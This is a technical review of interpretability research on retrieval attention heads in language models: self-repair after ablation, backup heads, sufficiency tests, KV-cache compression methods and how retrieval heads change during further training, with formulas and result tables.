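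*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which favors models that can work without them. McGrath and colleagues consider this explanation disproved because their model was trained without dropout and still compensated. Their result shows that dropout is not necessary for the effect, although dropout could still strengthen the effect in models that use it.

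The 70% figure from this experiment is only limited evidence about retrieval heads. The prompts contained no document to search, so the model had to recall facts from its weights. McGrath and colleagues also ablated one layer at a time, whereas a set of retrieval heads is usually spread over many layers. Removing the whole set would disable some of the later heads that might otherwise compensate for the loss of earlier ones.

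### How much of a loss is repaired

Rushing and Nanda measured repair one head at a time. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing else changed when the head was ablated, the logit would fall by that amount. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change and the expected one:

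self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the loss.

In the model with four parallel heads, ablating one lowers the logit by the full 2, so self-repair is zero even though the model still answers correctly. If the logit fell by only 1.2, self-repair would be 0.8. The measure therefore distinguishes compensation triggered by the ablation from spare capacity the model already had.

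Rushing and Nanda ablated each head in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text, replacing its output with what it produced on unrelated text, and ran similar tests on other models. For many heads in later layers, the layers that followed partly compensated for the loss. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the following layers hardly changed their output, and sometimes they overcompensated, raising the correct token's logit above its original value.

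They found two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair, and neither requires another head to take over the job. The first involves normalisation, a step that divides the final residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that is left:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

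Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and rescaling by 1.02 raises that to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% rescaling repairs more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as rough because the measurements are so noisy. The result also depends on how the head is ablated. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Normalisation offset some of the loss on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

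However, this kind of repair can't move the right answer above a rival with a higher logit. The final normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor (apart from a fixed bias in some models), so their order stays the same. If the right answer has a logit of 4 and its rival 5, scaling both up by 10% gives 4.4 and 5.5, and the model is still wrong. Repair through normalisation can therefore raise the right answer's logit substantially without changing whether the model finds the needle.

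The second mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, can produce self-repair without any other component taking over the removed head's work. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the logit of a token, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net increase of 0.3. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair.

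A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer offset a tenth or more of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Would retrieval heads have backups?

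Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many layers can each improve the model's current guess, and that a head stops acting once an earlier one has made the same improvement. If the earlier head is ablated, a later head makes the improvement instead. As partial support, they found some heads that write less when their own output is added back into their input, as if that output signaled that the improvement had already been made.

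Self-repair may not apply to every head. Rushing and Nanda report that induction heads did not seem to be repaired when ablated, though the evidence is anecdotal. They suggest that models may have dedicated heads for tasks as basic as induction. Retrieval heads do a similar job on literal needle tests, so they might lack backups for the same reason.

Their measure would also miss part of any repair among retrieval heads, because it covers only direct effects on the output. A head in the middle of the network may find the needle and pass the information to later heads without directly affecting the answer's logit. If another head took over that step, the recovery would not show up in their measure.

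*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tests whether other heads compensate for lost retrieval heads by removing the first ten from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads contributed more overall. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token that earlier heads have copied, also suppressed the answer less and less, and by the tenth removal they barely suppressed it at all.

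Part of the compensation is therefore limited. If copy-suppression heads subtract 3 from the answer's logit in the intact model, they can offset a loss of at most 3 by no longer suppressing it. Any further loss reduces the answer's lead in full unless backup heads make it up. This limit could contribute to curves like Bayram's, where the first removals have little effect and later ones have a large effect, although Bayram did not test for it.

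The same paper also examines what triggers the two responses. It removes the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, instead of ablating the retrieval heads altogether. The copy-suppression heads then opposed the answer less strongly, as they would if they react directly to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads did not increase their contribution, although they had after full ablation. They may respond to a change that reaches them through other components, and not simply to the absence of the retrieval heads' output.

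*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. In the task with the two names, it finds that the seven heads whose responses fit its account are all counterweights, components that push against the answer until what they oppose is removed. This explanation fits copy suppression well. It fits the backup head in *Conditional Co-Ablation* less well, because a counterweight would have started by opposing the right name, but that head already favoured it slightly and then favoured it more. Models probably have both kinds of response, so an increase in the answer's logit after the initial loss does not by itself show that another head has taken over.

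### Switching off the heads in use

Lin and colleagues tested whether other heads can replace retrieval heads while a model is writing its answer. At each token, they ran the model normally to see which heads were copying from the needle, then masked those heads and had the model choose the token again. In texts of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B failed at almost every combination of text length and needle position. Masking the same number of heads on average, either from the top of a fixed list or at random, caused failures at only some of them.

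They conclude from this that the active heads are irreplaceable. But about 13 heads are active on an average token, and even the top 20 on the fixed list include only eight or nine of them. The top 13 cannot include more, so masking them typically leaves at least four active heads. The experiment therefore compares removing every active head with removing perhaps half of them. Removing all of them should do more damage even if any of those heads could easily replace any other.

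Their second experiment tested directly whether other heads take over when active ones are masked. In texts of 5,000 tokens, they masked growing numbers of active heads, from none to about 70, and counted how many of the usual top 20 began copying only after the masking. With five or more heads masked, between 4.5 and 7 of the top 20 did so. If eight or nine of the 20 are normally active, that is roughly half of the remaining 11 or 12. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 heads were masked.

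These counts probably overstate how many replacement heads the model had on a typical token. For each answer, Lin and colleagues recorded the largest number of replacements at any single token, then averaged those peaks over 20 runs. They used peaks because retrieval often collapsed later in the answer, leaving no active heads, and those zeros would have lowered an ordinary average. The figure of five or six replacements is therefore an average peak, and the model may not have had that many throughout the answer.

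A head also counted as a replacement based on where it attended, regardless of what it wrote, so it might contribute almost nothing to the answer, like the "Eiffel Tower" head. To test whether the replacements helped, an experimenter could mask the first group while holding the replacements at their original level of activity, and check whether performance fell further. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses such a freezing experiment to confirm that backup heads restore performance on the name task, but Lin and colleagues do not report one for retrieval.

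As with Bayram's passphrases, all-or-nothing scoring could hide a partial recovery, and the string here is 36 characters long instead of five. An accuracy of zero means the model did not reliably recover the full string, but the replacement heads may still have supplied many of its tokens.

"Irreplaceable" is accurate only in the sense that, when enough of the heads in use are masked, the others do not immediately restore exact recall. The word is too strong for individual heads. Lin and colleagues' counts show that other heads move their attention to the needle as soon as the first ones are masked. They also masked the active heads as a group, so the model might do perfectly well without any particular one.

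Their results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, also suggest that the effect of masking heads depends on the model. Here they counted a head as active if enough of its attention went to the supporting passages, ignoring its attention to the start of the prompt and the most recent text. As they masked up to about 70 active heads, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score fell from about 70 to about 10, while Qwen3-8B's fell only from about 75 to about 50, according to the paper's charts. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B scored about 30 when it had to answer without seeing the passages. It therefore still seems to have obtained useful information from the text after the heads were masked, perhaps because it has more heads active at a time and 70 is a smaller share of them.

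Lin and colleagues also compared active heads with a fixed list for choosing which text to show a model. Whenever the model seemed unsure, their system picked five heads, found the parts of the context that those heads attended to most, and hid the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 0.56 with heads predicted to be active at that moment, 0.51 with five heads from the fixed list and about 0.37 with random heads, so the fixed list provided roughly three quarters of the improvement over random heads. In three other models the two methods scored within 0.02 of each other, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed list did better, at 0.54 against 0.50. These results show that the fixed heads often attend to passages that are nearly as useful, but the experiment doesn't test whether they can do the active heads' work inside the model.

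## Is a small set of heads enough for retrieval?

A few per cent of a model's heads can be enough to pass a needle-in-a-haystack test, but the smallest sets come from models that researchers retrained after removing the other heads. Without retraining, the sets that work contain roughly 15% to 50% of the heads. As the set shrinks, accuracy falls on tasks that combine several facts before it falls on needle tests.

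Ablation cannot answer this question because a set of heads can be necessary without being sufficient. In the two-head model where both heads are needed, for example, head A is necessary but cannot retrieve alone. A sufficiency test therefore leaves the chosen heads unchanged and restricts all the others. Usually the others can attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so only the chosen heads can attend to the text in between.

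In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a simple test of this with questions about long documents. When they limited every head to the most recent 4,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 46.9 to 40.8. Letting the retrieval heads, about 15% of the total, attend to all the tokens again raised the score to 45.5. Doing the same for randomly chosen heads instead gave a score of 40.7.

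A score of 45.5 is 97% of the intact model's, which sounds like almost complete sufficiency. But the random heads reach 87% by the same measure, because the model can answer most of these questions without distant text. A better measure counts only what the restriction took away:

recovered share = (S_chosen − S_none) / (S_all − S_none)

Here S_all is the score when every head can attend to distant text, S_none is the score when no head can, and S_chosen is the score when only the chosen heads can. The retrieval heads recovered about three quarters of the difference between S_all and S_none, and the random heads recovered none of it.

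### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe two kinds of head that together perform retrieval. Suppose a prompt lists pairs such as "scallops:84", one per line, and asks for the value of "scallops". A gather head collects each line's content into its last token, the newline. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these newline tokens, gives the most weight to the one for the matching line, and so retrieves "84".

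They tested this on MMLU, where the model has to give the letter of the correct option. They cut layers off the end of Llama-3.1-8B until any further cut would have made its accuracy collapse, which left 18 of the 32 layers. Then they removed all but one or two heads in the last two remaining layers.

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One gather head and one aggregate head | 66.3 |
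| Aggregate head only | 24.4 |
| Gather head only | 25.6 |
| Neither | 25.6 |

Guessing would give 25%, so both heads are needed here. Bick and colleagues also let the gather head attend only within each option and the aggregate head only to the options' last tokens. Accuracy held, which is good evidence that the heads work as described.

The two heads are sufficient only in a limited sense, because all 512 heads in the first 16 layers stayed in place. The full model also has alternatives to these two heads, including a second aggregate head in the same layer. When the full model had to look up a value among 20 pairs, removing the aggregate head lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 62%, and removing the gather head lowered it to 76%.

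A gather head attends only within one line or one answer option, so it works normally even when it can see back only a few hundred tokens. A sufficiency test that restricts all but a small set of heads to nearby text will therefore count the aggregate heads but miss the gather heads, although retrieval needs both.

### Keeping ten heads and retraining the rest

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, kept only 10 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the other 502 with state-space models (SSMs), recurrent units that do not look back at earlier tokens. An SSM instead carries a state h of fixed size through the text and updates it at each token:

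hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, Aₜ determines how much of the old state to keep, and Bₜ determines what to add. Because the state doesn't grow with the text, exact details of a long passage tend to get lost.

To choose the ten heads, they removed each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell on the task of looking up a value in a list. Such a ranking can miss heads that can replace one another. They then trained the new units to reproduce the output of the original layers, and after that used distillation, which trained the whole hybrid (the student) to match the predictions of a full transformer (the teacher). Training used 12 billion tokens of educational web pages and maths text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

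The student with ten attention heads reached 95.0% of the teacher's average score on five tasks that depend on retrieval. A student with no attention heads reached 49.2%, one with five reached 88.3%, and one with forty reached 95.4%, so having more than ten helped little. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a student that kept ten heads, 3% of the total, reached 96.4%.

Bick and colleagues also trained a student that kept all 512 of Llama's heads. This student is a fairer reference point than the teacher because it was also trained by distillation. The last column of the table shows the recovered share calculated from their scores.

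| Task | No heads kept | 10 heads kept | All 512 kept | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 13.2 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.5% |
| Extract facts from web pages (SWDE) | 27.7 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 91% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 25.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 87% |
| Predict a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 50.7 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 66% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 39.2 | 42.1 | 45.0 | 50% |

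Ten heads are clearly enough for looking up a value and nearly enough for extracting facts from web pages. On MMLU, they recovered only half of the difference that attention makes, but that difference is small.

The 95% figure also depends heavily on the lookup task, which accounts for 59% of the total improvement from keeping ten heads and is the same task Bick and colleagues used to choose those heads. Without this task, the ten-head student reaches 93% of the teacher's average and the student with no heads reaches 66%. The improvement is still large, but it starts from a much higher base than in the headline comparison.

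### Did the ten heads already do the work?

The student's ten heads may do more than they did in the teacher, because training can move a function into the remaining heads, as it did in Voita and colleagues' translation model.

Bick and colleagues trained students that kept every head in a few evenly spaced layers. One kept the 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11, none of which are in the top ten, and reached only 82.1% of the teacher's average. The student with just the top ten heads did better, which is good evidence that the ranking picks out useful heads, although they did not train a student with ten random heads for comparison.

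However, after retraining, the same student scored 97.6% on the lookup task without any of the ten heads that seemed most important in the teacher. It kept three heads ranked between 12th and 20th, which may have taken over their role. At least for this task, the top ten are one of several sufficient sets.

The recurrent units also did some of the retrieval. In a student with 20 attention heads, removing a single SSM unit in layer 9 cut lookup accuracy from 99.3% to 1.6%, and removing any one of four others brought it below 70%. Shrinking the SSM state from 64 to 8 lowered lookup accuracy to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered it to 72.6%. The paper's claim that its hybrid needs five to six times less memory than comparable hybrids assumes a state of 8, at which even a student with 20 heads reached only 90% of the teacher's average.

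An experiment in the 2025 paper better shows what heads can do without retraining. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of an SSM copy of Llama-3.1-8B separately to imitate the original layer, then assembled the layers without training them together. The copy scored 33% on MMLU, against 67% for the original. Putting back one original aggregate head raised the score to 44%, and adding the second aggregate head from the same layer raised it to 50%. Putting back most other original layers in full made little difference or lowered the score. Recovering half of the gap is a large effect for two of the model's 1,024 heads, but the other half remained.

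### Hybrids trained from the start

Some developers train hybrids of attention and recurrent layers from scratch. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested three of these models, Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. With attention switched off, all three failed the needle test completely. Repeating the context and question in the prompt, which can help recurrent models, did not help.

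The paper reports near-perfect retrieval in Jamba with 15% of the attention heads (5 of the 32 in each attention layer). Jamba's MMLU score fell by six points in this condition, compared with about 42 points without attention. Five heads per layer must be close to the minimum, since the paper places Jamba's collapse at six heads per layer in one passage and four in another.

Jamba has only four attention layers, so 15% of its attention heads is about 20 heads. In a transformer with 1,024 heads, 20 would be about 2%. The percentages for Jamba (15%) and the distilled model (2%) are the furthest apart, but they may describe similar numbers of heads.

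But these 20 heads could change from token to token, because at each step Michalak and Abreu kept the heads whose attention was most concentrated. Lin and colleagues found that the active heads in other models do change this way, so the model may have used many more than 20 heads over a whole answer.

The experiments also usually restricted the heads only while the model wrote its answer, after every head had processed the prompt. When they restricted prompt processing as well, Jamba's results hardly changed, but the smaller RecurrentGemma immediately fell to 20% accuracy. Heads that do nothing visible during the answer may have prepared the text beforehand, as gather heads do. The prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long, and RecurrentGemma's attention covers only the last 2,048 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about very long texts.

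### Full memory for some heads only

Sufficiency is also worth testing for commercial reasons. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which can take up more than 100 gigabytes for a million tokens. If only some heads need access to distant text, the model can discard most of the cache for the others.

Tang and colleagues found retrieval heads by feeding the model random tokens repeated four times. They kept a full cache for the 14% of heads that behaved most like induction heads, and for another 1% that attend to earlier copies of the current token. For the remaining heads, they kept only the first four tokens, a window of recent ones, and a "compensation token" that averages the keys and values of the discarded tokens. In Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, the needle-in-a-haystack score rose steadily with the share of heads that had a full cache.

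| Heads with a full cache | Needle score (%) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 69.5 |
| 9% | 78.4 |
| 12% | 84.6 |
| 15% | 86.6 |
| All | 87.1 |

The weights did not change, so training could not have moved retrieval into the heads that kept full access to the text. When 15% of heads kept it, almost nothing was lost. The result for 6% is harder to interpret because the other heads still had some access to the needle. They could see the last 4,000 tokens or the last fifth of the text, whichever was longer, and the compensation token gave them a rough summary of the rest. Tang and colleagues report that needle scores fell clearly without that token.

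Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, let an optimiser choose the heads. Each head received an adjustable gate α between 0 and 1, and its output became

α · (full attention) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and most recent tokens only)

The optimiser adjusted the gates, but not the model's weights, to keep the model's final internal state close to the original while it recalled ten hidden passkeys. A penalty pushed every gate towards zero, so a gate stayed high only if restricting its head changed the output. Full attention in 25% of the heads was enough to match the original model on the needle test for Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for Llama-3-8B.

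A more recent method, RTPurbo, combines head selection with brief retraining. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 210 of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which they round to 15%. The other heads could attend only to the first four tokens and the last 8,192. When the model generated text, even the chosen heads attended only to tokens that a small learned index marked as relevant. Zhou and colleagues then trained the restricted model for about 600 steps to match its original predictions. They compare RTPurbo with an untrained version of RazorAttention that also keeps 15% of the heads.

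| Task | All heads | RazorAttention, no retraining | RTPurbo, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one of many similar needles (64,000 tokens) | 99.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Trace a chain of variables (64,000 tokens) | 96.8 | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| HotpotQA | 54.6 | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| MuSiQue | 38.3 | 29.2 | 35.3 |

Both methods lost about one point on needle-in-a-haystack tests. On MuSiQue, where the model must combine several facts, the untrained method lost about a quarter of its score. RTPurbo lost only three points, although it restricts attention further. Retraining probably explains much of this difference, but the two methods also choose heads differently.

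The smallest sufficient set also depends on the task. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the share of chosen heads from 15% to 10%, accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 97.4% on the test with many needles, but from 88.2% to 79.3% on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Raising the share to 30% did not improve accuracy on either task. The maths prompts are under 300 tokens long, while the model's reasoning averages about 10,000, so the distant text it could no longer use properly was probably its own earlier reasoning.

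### Why the share ranges from 2% to 50%

The studies differ in what they count as a head, what they allow the other heads to do, and whether they retrain the model.

| Study | Model | Heads with full access | What replaces the others' access | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | Recurrent units | 12 billion tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 14% | Last 8,192 tokens | About 600 steps |
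| Tang and colleagues | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 15% | Last 4,000 tokens or more, and an average of the rest | None |
| Michalak and Abreu | Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 16% at a time | Nothing | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 25% | First and most recent tokens | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 50% | First and most recent tokens | None |

The jump from 25% to 50% between the two Llama models may largely result from how retrieval heads are counted. Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention with four query heads per group, and Xiao and colleagues have to keep or discard the cache for the whole group. A group therefore counts as a retrieval head if even one of its query heads has to attend to distant text. If 15% of query heads had to do so and were scattered at random, the share of groups with at least one such head would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. The share would be lower if these heads tended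 to be in the same groups.

A shorter window also tends to increase the number of heads that seem to need full access. When Xiao and colleagues selected heads, the restricted ones could attend only to the first 128 tokens and the last 256. This restriction would change the output of a head that usually attends a thousand tokens back, but the 8,192-token window that Zhou and colleagues allow would not.

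Long retraining and recurrent units, which can carry some information from any distance, help make the 2% figure possible. Bick and colleagues also count a student as successful if it reaches 95% of the teacher's average, whereas the cache methods aim for almost no loss. They tested only models with fewer than three billion parameters and acknowledge that larger models, or questions that require several retrieval steps, may need heads that their lookup task does not identify.

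## Do models differ in how concentrated retrieval is?

Models differ in how concentrated their retrieval scores are, but the differences do not reliably predict how badly a model fails without its top heads. One group of researchers reports that models with concentrated scores depend more on their top heads, but data from another study suggest the opposite.

### Training a model against a copy without retrieval heads

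In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki use retrieval heads to improve a model. Their method, RetMask, uses Wu and colleagues' copying score to find these heads and masks them in a copy of the model. The original and the copy answer the same nearly 300,000 user requests, and RetMask then trains the original to prefer its own answers to the copy's.

This preference training works on pairs of answers. For an answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give that answer than it was before training. The loss for a pair is

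−log σ(β · [r(own answer) − r(masked copy's answer)])

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the model comes to favour its own answer over the copy's. If masking hardly changes the answers, the pairs contain little to learn from, so RetMask should help most in models that depend heavily on the masked heads.

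Ma and Okazaki tested the trained models on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks such as answering questions with citations and ranking passages. The table gives scores at 128,000 tokens, with controls that masked other heads.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Retrieval heads masked in the copy | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Only non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 |
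| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 45.86 |

RetMask raised Llama's score by 2.28 points and Qwen3's by 0.89. Masking non-retrieval heads produced about a third of the gain in Llama but most of it in Qwen3. Random masking in Qwen3 scored slightly higher than RetMask in one of the paper's tables and slightly lower, at 45.37, in another. Averaged over five text lengths, RetMask beat the non-retrieval control by 1.17 points in Llama and 0.58 in Qwen3. Each score comes from a single training run.

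The first version of the paper also reported little effect on Olmo-3-7B-Think, which it attributed to retrieval being spread over many heads in that model. After Ma and Okazaki corrected an implementation error in the Olmo experiments, RetMask improved both Olmo-3 models they tested. The corrected paper still links the gains to concentration. Llama gained most, followed by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, and Ma and Okazaki say that in the less concentrated models the remaining heads collectively compensate for the masked ones.

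They did not test this directly. A direct test would mask the heads in each model, compare the losses, and measure whether the remaining heads then contributed more. They report a masking curve only for Llama, whose accuracy on maths problems fell below 10% once they masked more than 60 heads. They also compare concentration in only three models, because Olmo-3-7B-Think reasons before it answers, so its retrieval scores are not comparable with the others'. If concentration had no effect on the gains, three models would still line up in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

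The choice of cut-off also affects which model seems to benefit more. Ma and Okazaki masked the 40 heads scoring above 0.1 in Llama and the 79 scoring above 0.05 in Qwen3, because those cut-offs worked best in a pilot experiment that used HELMET at 128,000 tokens with a simpler scoring method.

| Cut-off | Gain in Llama-3.1-8B | Gain in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.16 |

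With a cut-off of 0.05 for both models, Qwen3 gained slightly more than Llama. Another table in the paper lists Qwen3's gain as 0.72, perhaps from a different run, so the two models' gains may have been close. Either way, the large difference in the main results partly depends on how many heads the experimenters masked.

### Concentrated scores with milder damage

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, 86% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B had a retrieval score of exactly zero, whereas most heads in OLMo-2-7B showed some sign of retrieval. By Ma and Okazaki's reasoning, Qwen2.5 should be more fragile, but it still repeated more than half of the passphrases without its detected heads, while OLMo-2 repeated none.

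Which model is more fragile depends on the kind of damage. When Bayram took half of each model's detected heads and disabled only the dimensions useful over long distances, Qwen2.5 lost 72 points and OLMo-2 lost 12.5. Bayram suggests concentration and differences in how the models encode position as possible reasons for Qwen2.5's larger loss in such tests.

It is also unclear how much more concentrated retrieval is in Qwen2.5. The two models have similar shares of heads above the usual cut-off of 0.1 (7.5% and 8.5%). The 86% figure appears to come from a check with only 30 samples, in which a head that finds the needle 2% of the time has more than a 50% chance of scoring exactly zero. More samples would therefore reduce the share of zeros even if the model stayed the same.

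Even an accurate measure of concentration might fail to predict the damage, because a detector can miss heads that help with retrieval. Suppose two models each answer correctly only if the right answer's logit exceeds a rival answer's logit of 4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads above the cut-off | 10, each adding 1 | 20, each adding 0.75 |
| Helpful heads with a score of zero | 5, each adding 1 | none |
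| Logit with all heads on | 15 | 15 |
| Logit without the detected heads | 5 | 0 |
| Answer after the ablation | correct | wrong |

Model A's scores are more concentrated, but it can still retrieve the needle after the detected heads are removed because the detector missed five useful heads. It might have missed them because, for example, they attend to the needle but give slightly more weight to the first token of the prompt. These five heads do not compensate for the removed ones, since each adds 1 both before and after the removal.

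A fixed cut-off can also remove different shares of the heads involved in retrieval in different models. If 86% of Qwen2.5's 784 heads score zero, about 110 score above zero, and removing the 58 above the cut-off leaves around 50 that sometimes attend to the needle. These could account for some of the passphrases the model still repeated, but OLMo-2 also kept many weak heads, and they were not enough to preserve retrieval. A fair comparison would require removing heads in small steps, so that the result did not depend on a single cut-off.

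An apparent difference between models can disappear when a different test is used to choose the retrieval heads. In one comparison, with heads chosen by the usual quick test, disabling the long-distance dimensions in half of them lowered Qwen2.5's score by 92.5 points and Mistral-7B's by 20.5. With heads chosen by a stricter test, both scores fell by 100 points. Bayram therefore claims that all the models depend on these dimensions, but does not claim that some depend on them more than others.

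### Do different models need the same heads?

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues compared three models with seven to eight billion parameters. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. For each task they removed the top-ranked QRHeads and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

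Within each model, disabling the heads chosen for one task generally hurt performance on the others too. This suggests that the tasks rely on a shared set of heads, at least for extracting facts from this kind of document.

A head in one model has no natural counterpart in another, so Anand and colleagues compared, task by task, how much damage removing heads caused. The tasks whose heads caused the most damage in one model were mostly not the tasks whose heads caused the most damage in another. After controlling for the number of heads removed, the damage in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another (an R² of 0.02 to 0.15).

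The models were more alike in which tasks failed after an ablation, with an R² of 0.18 to 0.59. Some questions may be vulnerable in any model because they have strong competing answers. For example, a company's report might list profits for three years, so even slight damage could lead a model to pick the wrong year. If each comparison uses eight points, one per task, R² would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the lower values are weak evidence of similarity.

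Anand and colleagues also restored the heads' original outputs after the ablation. This recovered much, and sometimes nearly all, of the log-probability that the right answer had lost. Restoring random heads, bottom-ranked heads or other heads in the same layers did not. The chosen heads therefore carry information about the answer in all three models, even though the sets of heads whose removal does damage do not match.

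### What later training preserves

A model mostly keeps its retrieval heads through later training. Wu and colleagues compared the scores of all heads in a base model with those in versions of it that were trained on longer texts, trained for chat, or converted to a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. The correlation was above 0.8. Most heads score near zero, so the correlation depends largely on the few high scorers, and these must have been mostly the same heads before and after the later training.

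The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two families could organise retrieval in the same way and still show almost no correlation. For example, swapping heads 3 and 7, along with their parts of the output projection, would leave a model's computation unchanged, but its scores would no longer match the original's head by head.

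In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained nine 0.6-billion-parameter models from scratch on short texts, then trained them further on texts of up to 262,144 tokens. Before the second stage, the nine models had 52 retrieval heads in total. Afterwards, 51 of these still qualified as retrieval heads, and so did 14 others.

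A head can start to qualify as a retrieval head even if its own weights hardly change. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during the second stage, 60 of the same 65 heads still passed the test. Presumably the rest of the network had changed the vectors that reached these heads, although some scaling factors for queries and keys could also still change.

A much larger model also kept its old retrieval heads and added new ones. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters, through 200 billion tokens of training, mostly on long texts. The number of retrieval heads rose, as did the average score of those present at the start. According to Tokui and colleagues' summary of the paper, the highest-ranked heads stayed largely the same late in training.

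Liang and colleagues propose retrieval heads as a way to monitor such training with little compute, because their number correlated at 0.82 with performance on questions from the long-text benchmark RULER. The correlation was only 0.57 on the LongBio benchmark. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used the same definition and found that retrieval-head measures captured much of the early learning but not all of the later gains in using long texts.

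Training can also make retrieval more concentrated. After Ma and Okazaki trained Llama with RetMask, the heads they had masked in a copy of the model scored 0.051 higher on average, while the other heads gained only 0.001.

### Fewer, wider heads

The share of heads that do retrieval also depends on how wide the heads are. Tokui and colleagues kept the total width of each attention layer fixed but divided it into different numbers of heads. The table shows averages over three training runs for each design and includes only the heads that could attend to the entire text. Scores are averages over 13 RULER tasks.

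| Heads per layer | Width of each head | All such heads | Retrieval heads | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 4 | 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads stayed between six and eight, while their share of all heads more than tripled. Measured by that share, retrieval is least concentrated in the model with the widest heads, although that model has slightly fewer retrieval heads than the others. Its heads are each four times as wide as those in the first design, so retrieval also takes up more of its attention parameters. A figure such as "about one head in twenty" is therefore hard to compare between models whose heads differ in width.

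The models with wider heads scored higher, but results varied enough between runs that the best run with narrow heads beat the worst run with the widest ones. Models with three billion parameters showed the same ranking, with one run per design. Most of the benefit seems to come from wider queries and keys, which determine where a head reads. In the smaller models, widening only the queries and keys gave a score of 37.8, while widening only the values gave 31.3, the same as the narrow design. The paper reports no ablation of the retrieval heads, so it is unknown whether losing one wide head does more harm than losing one narrow head.

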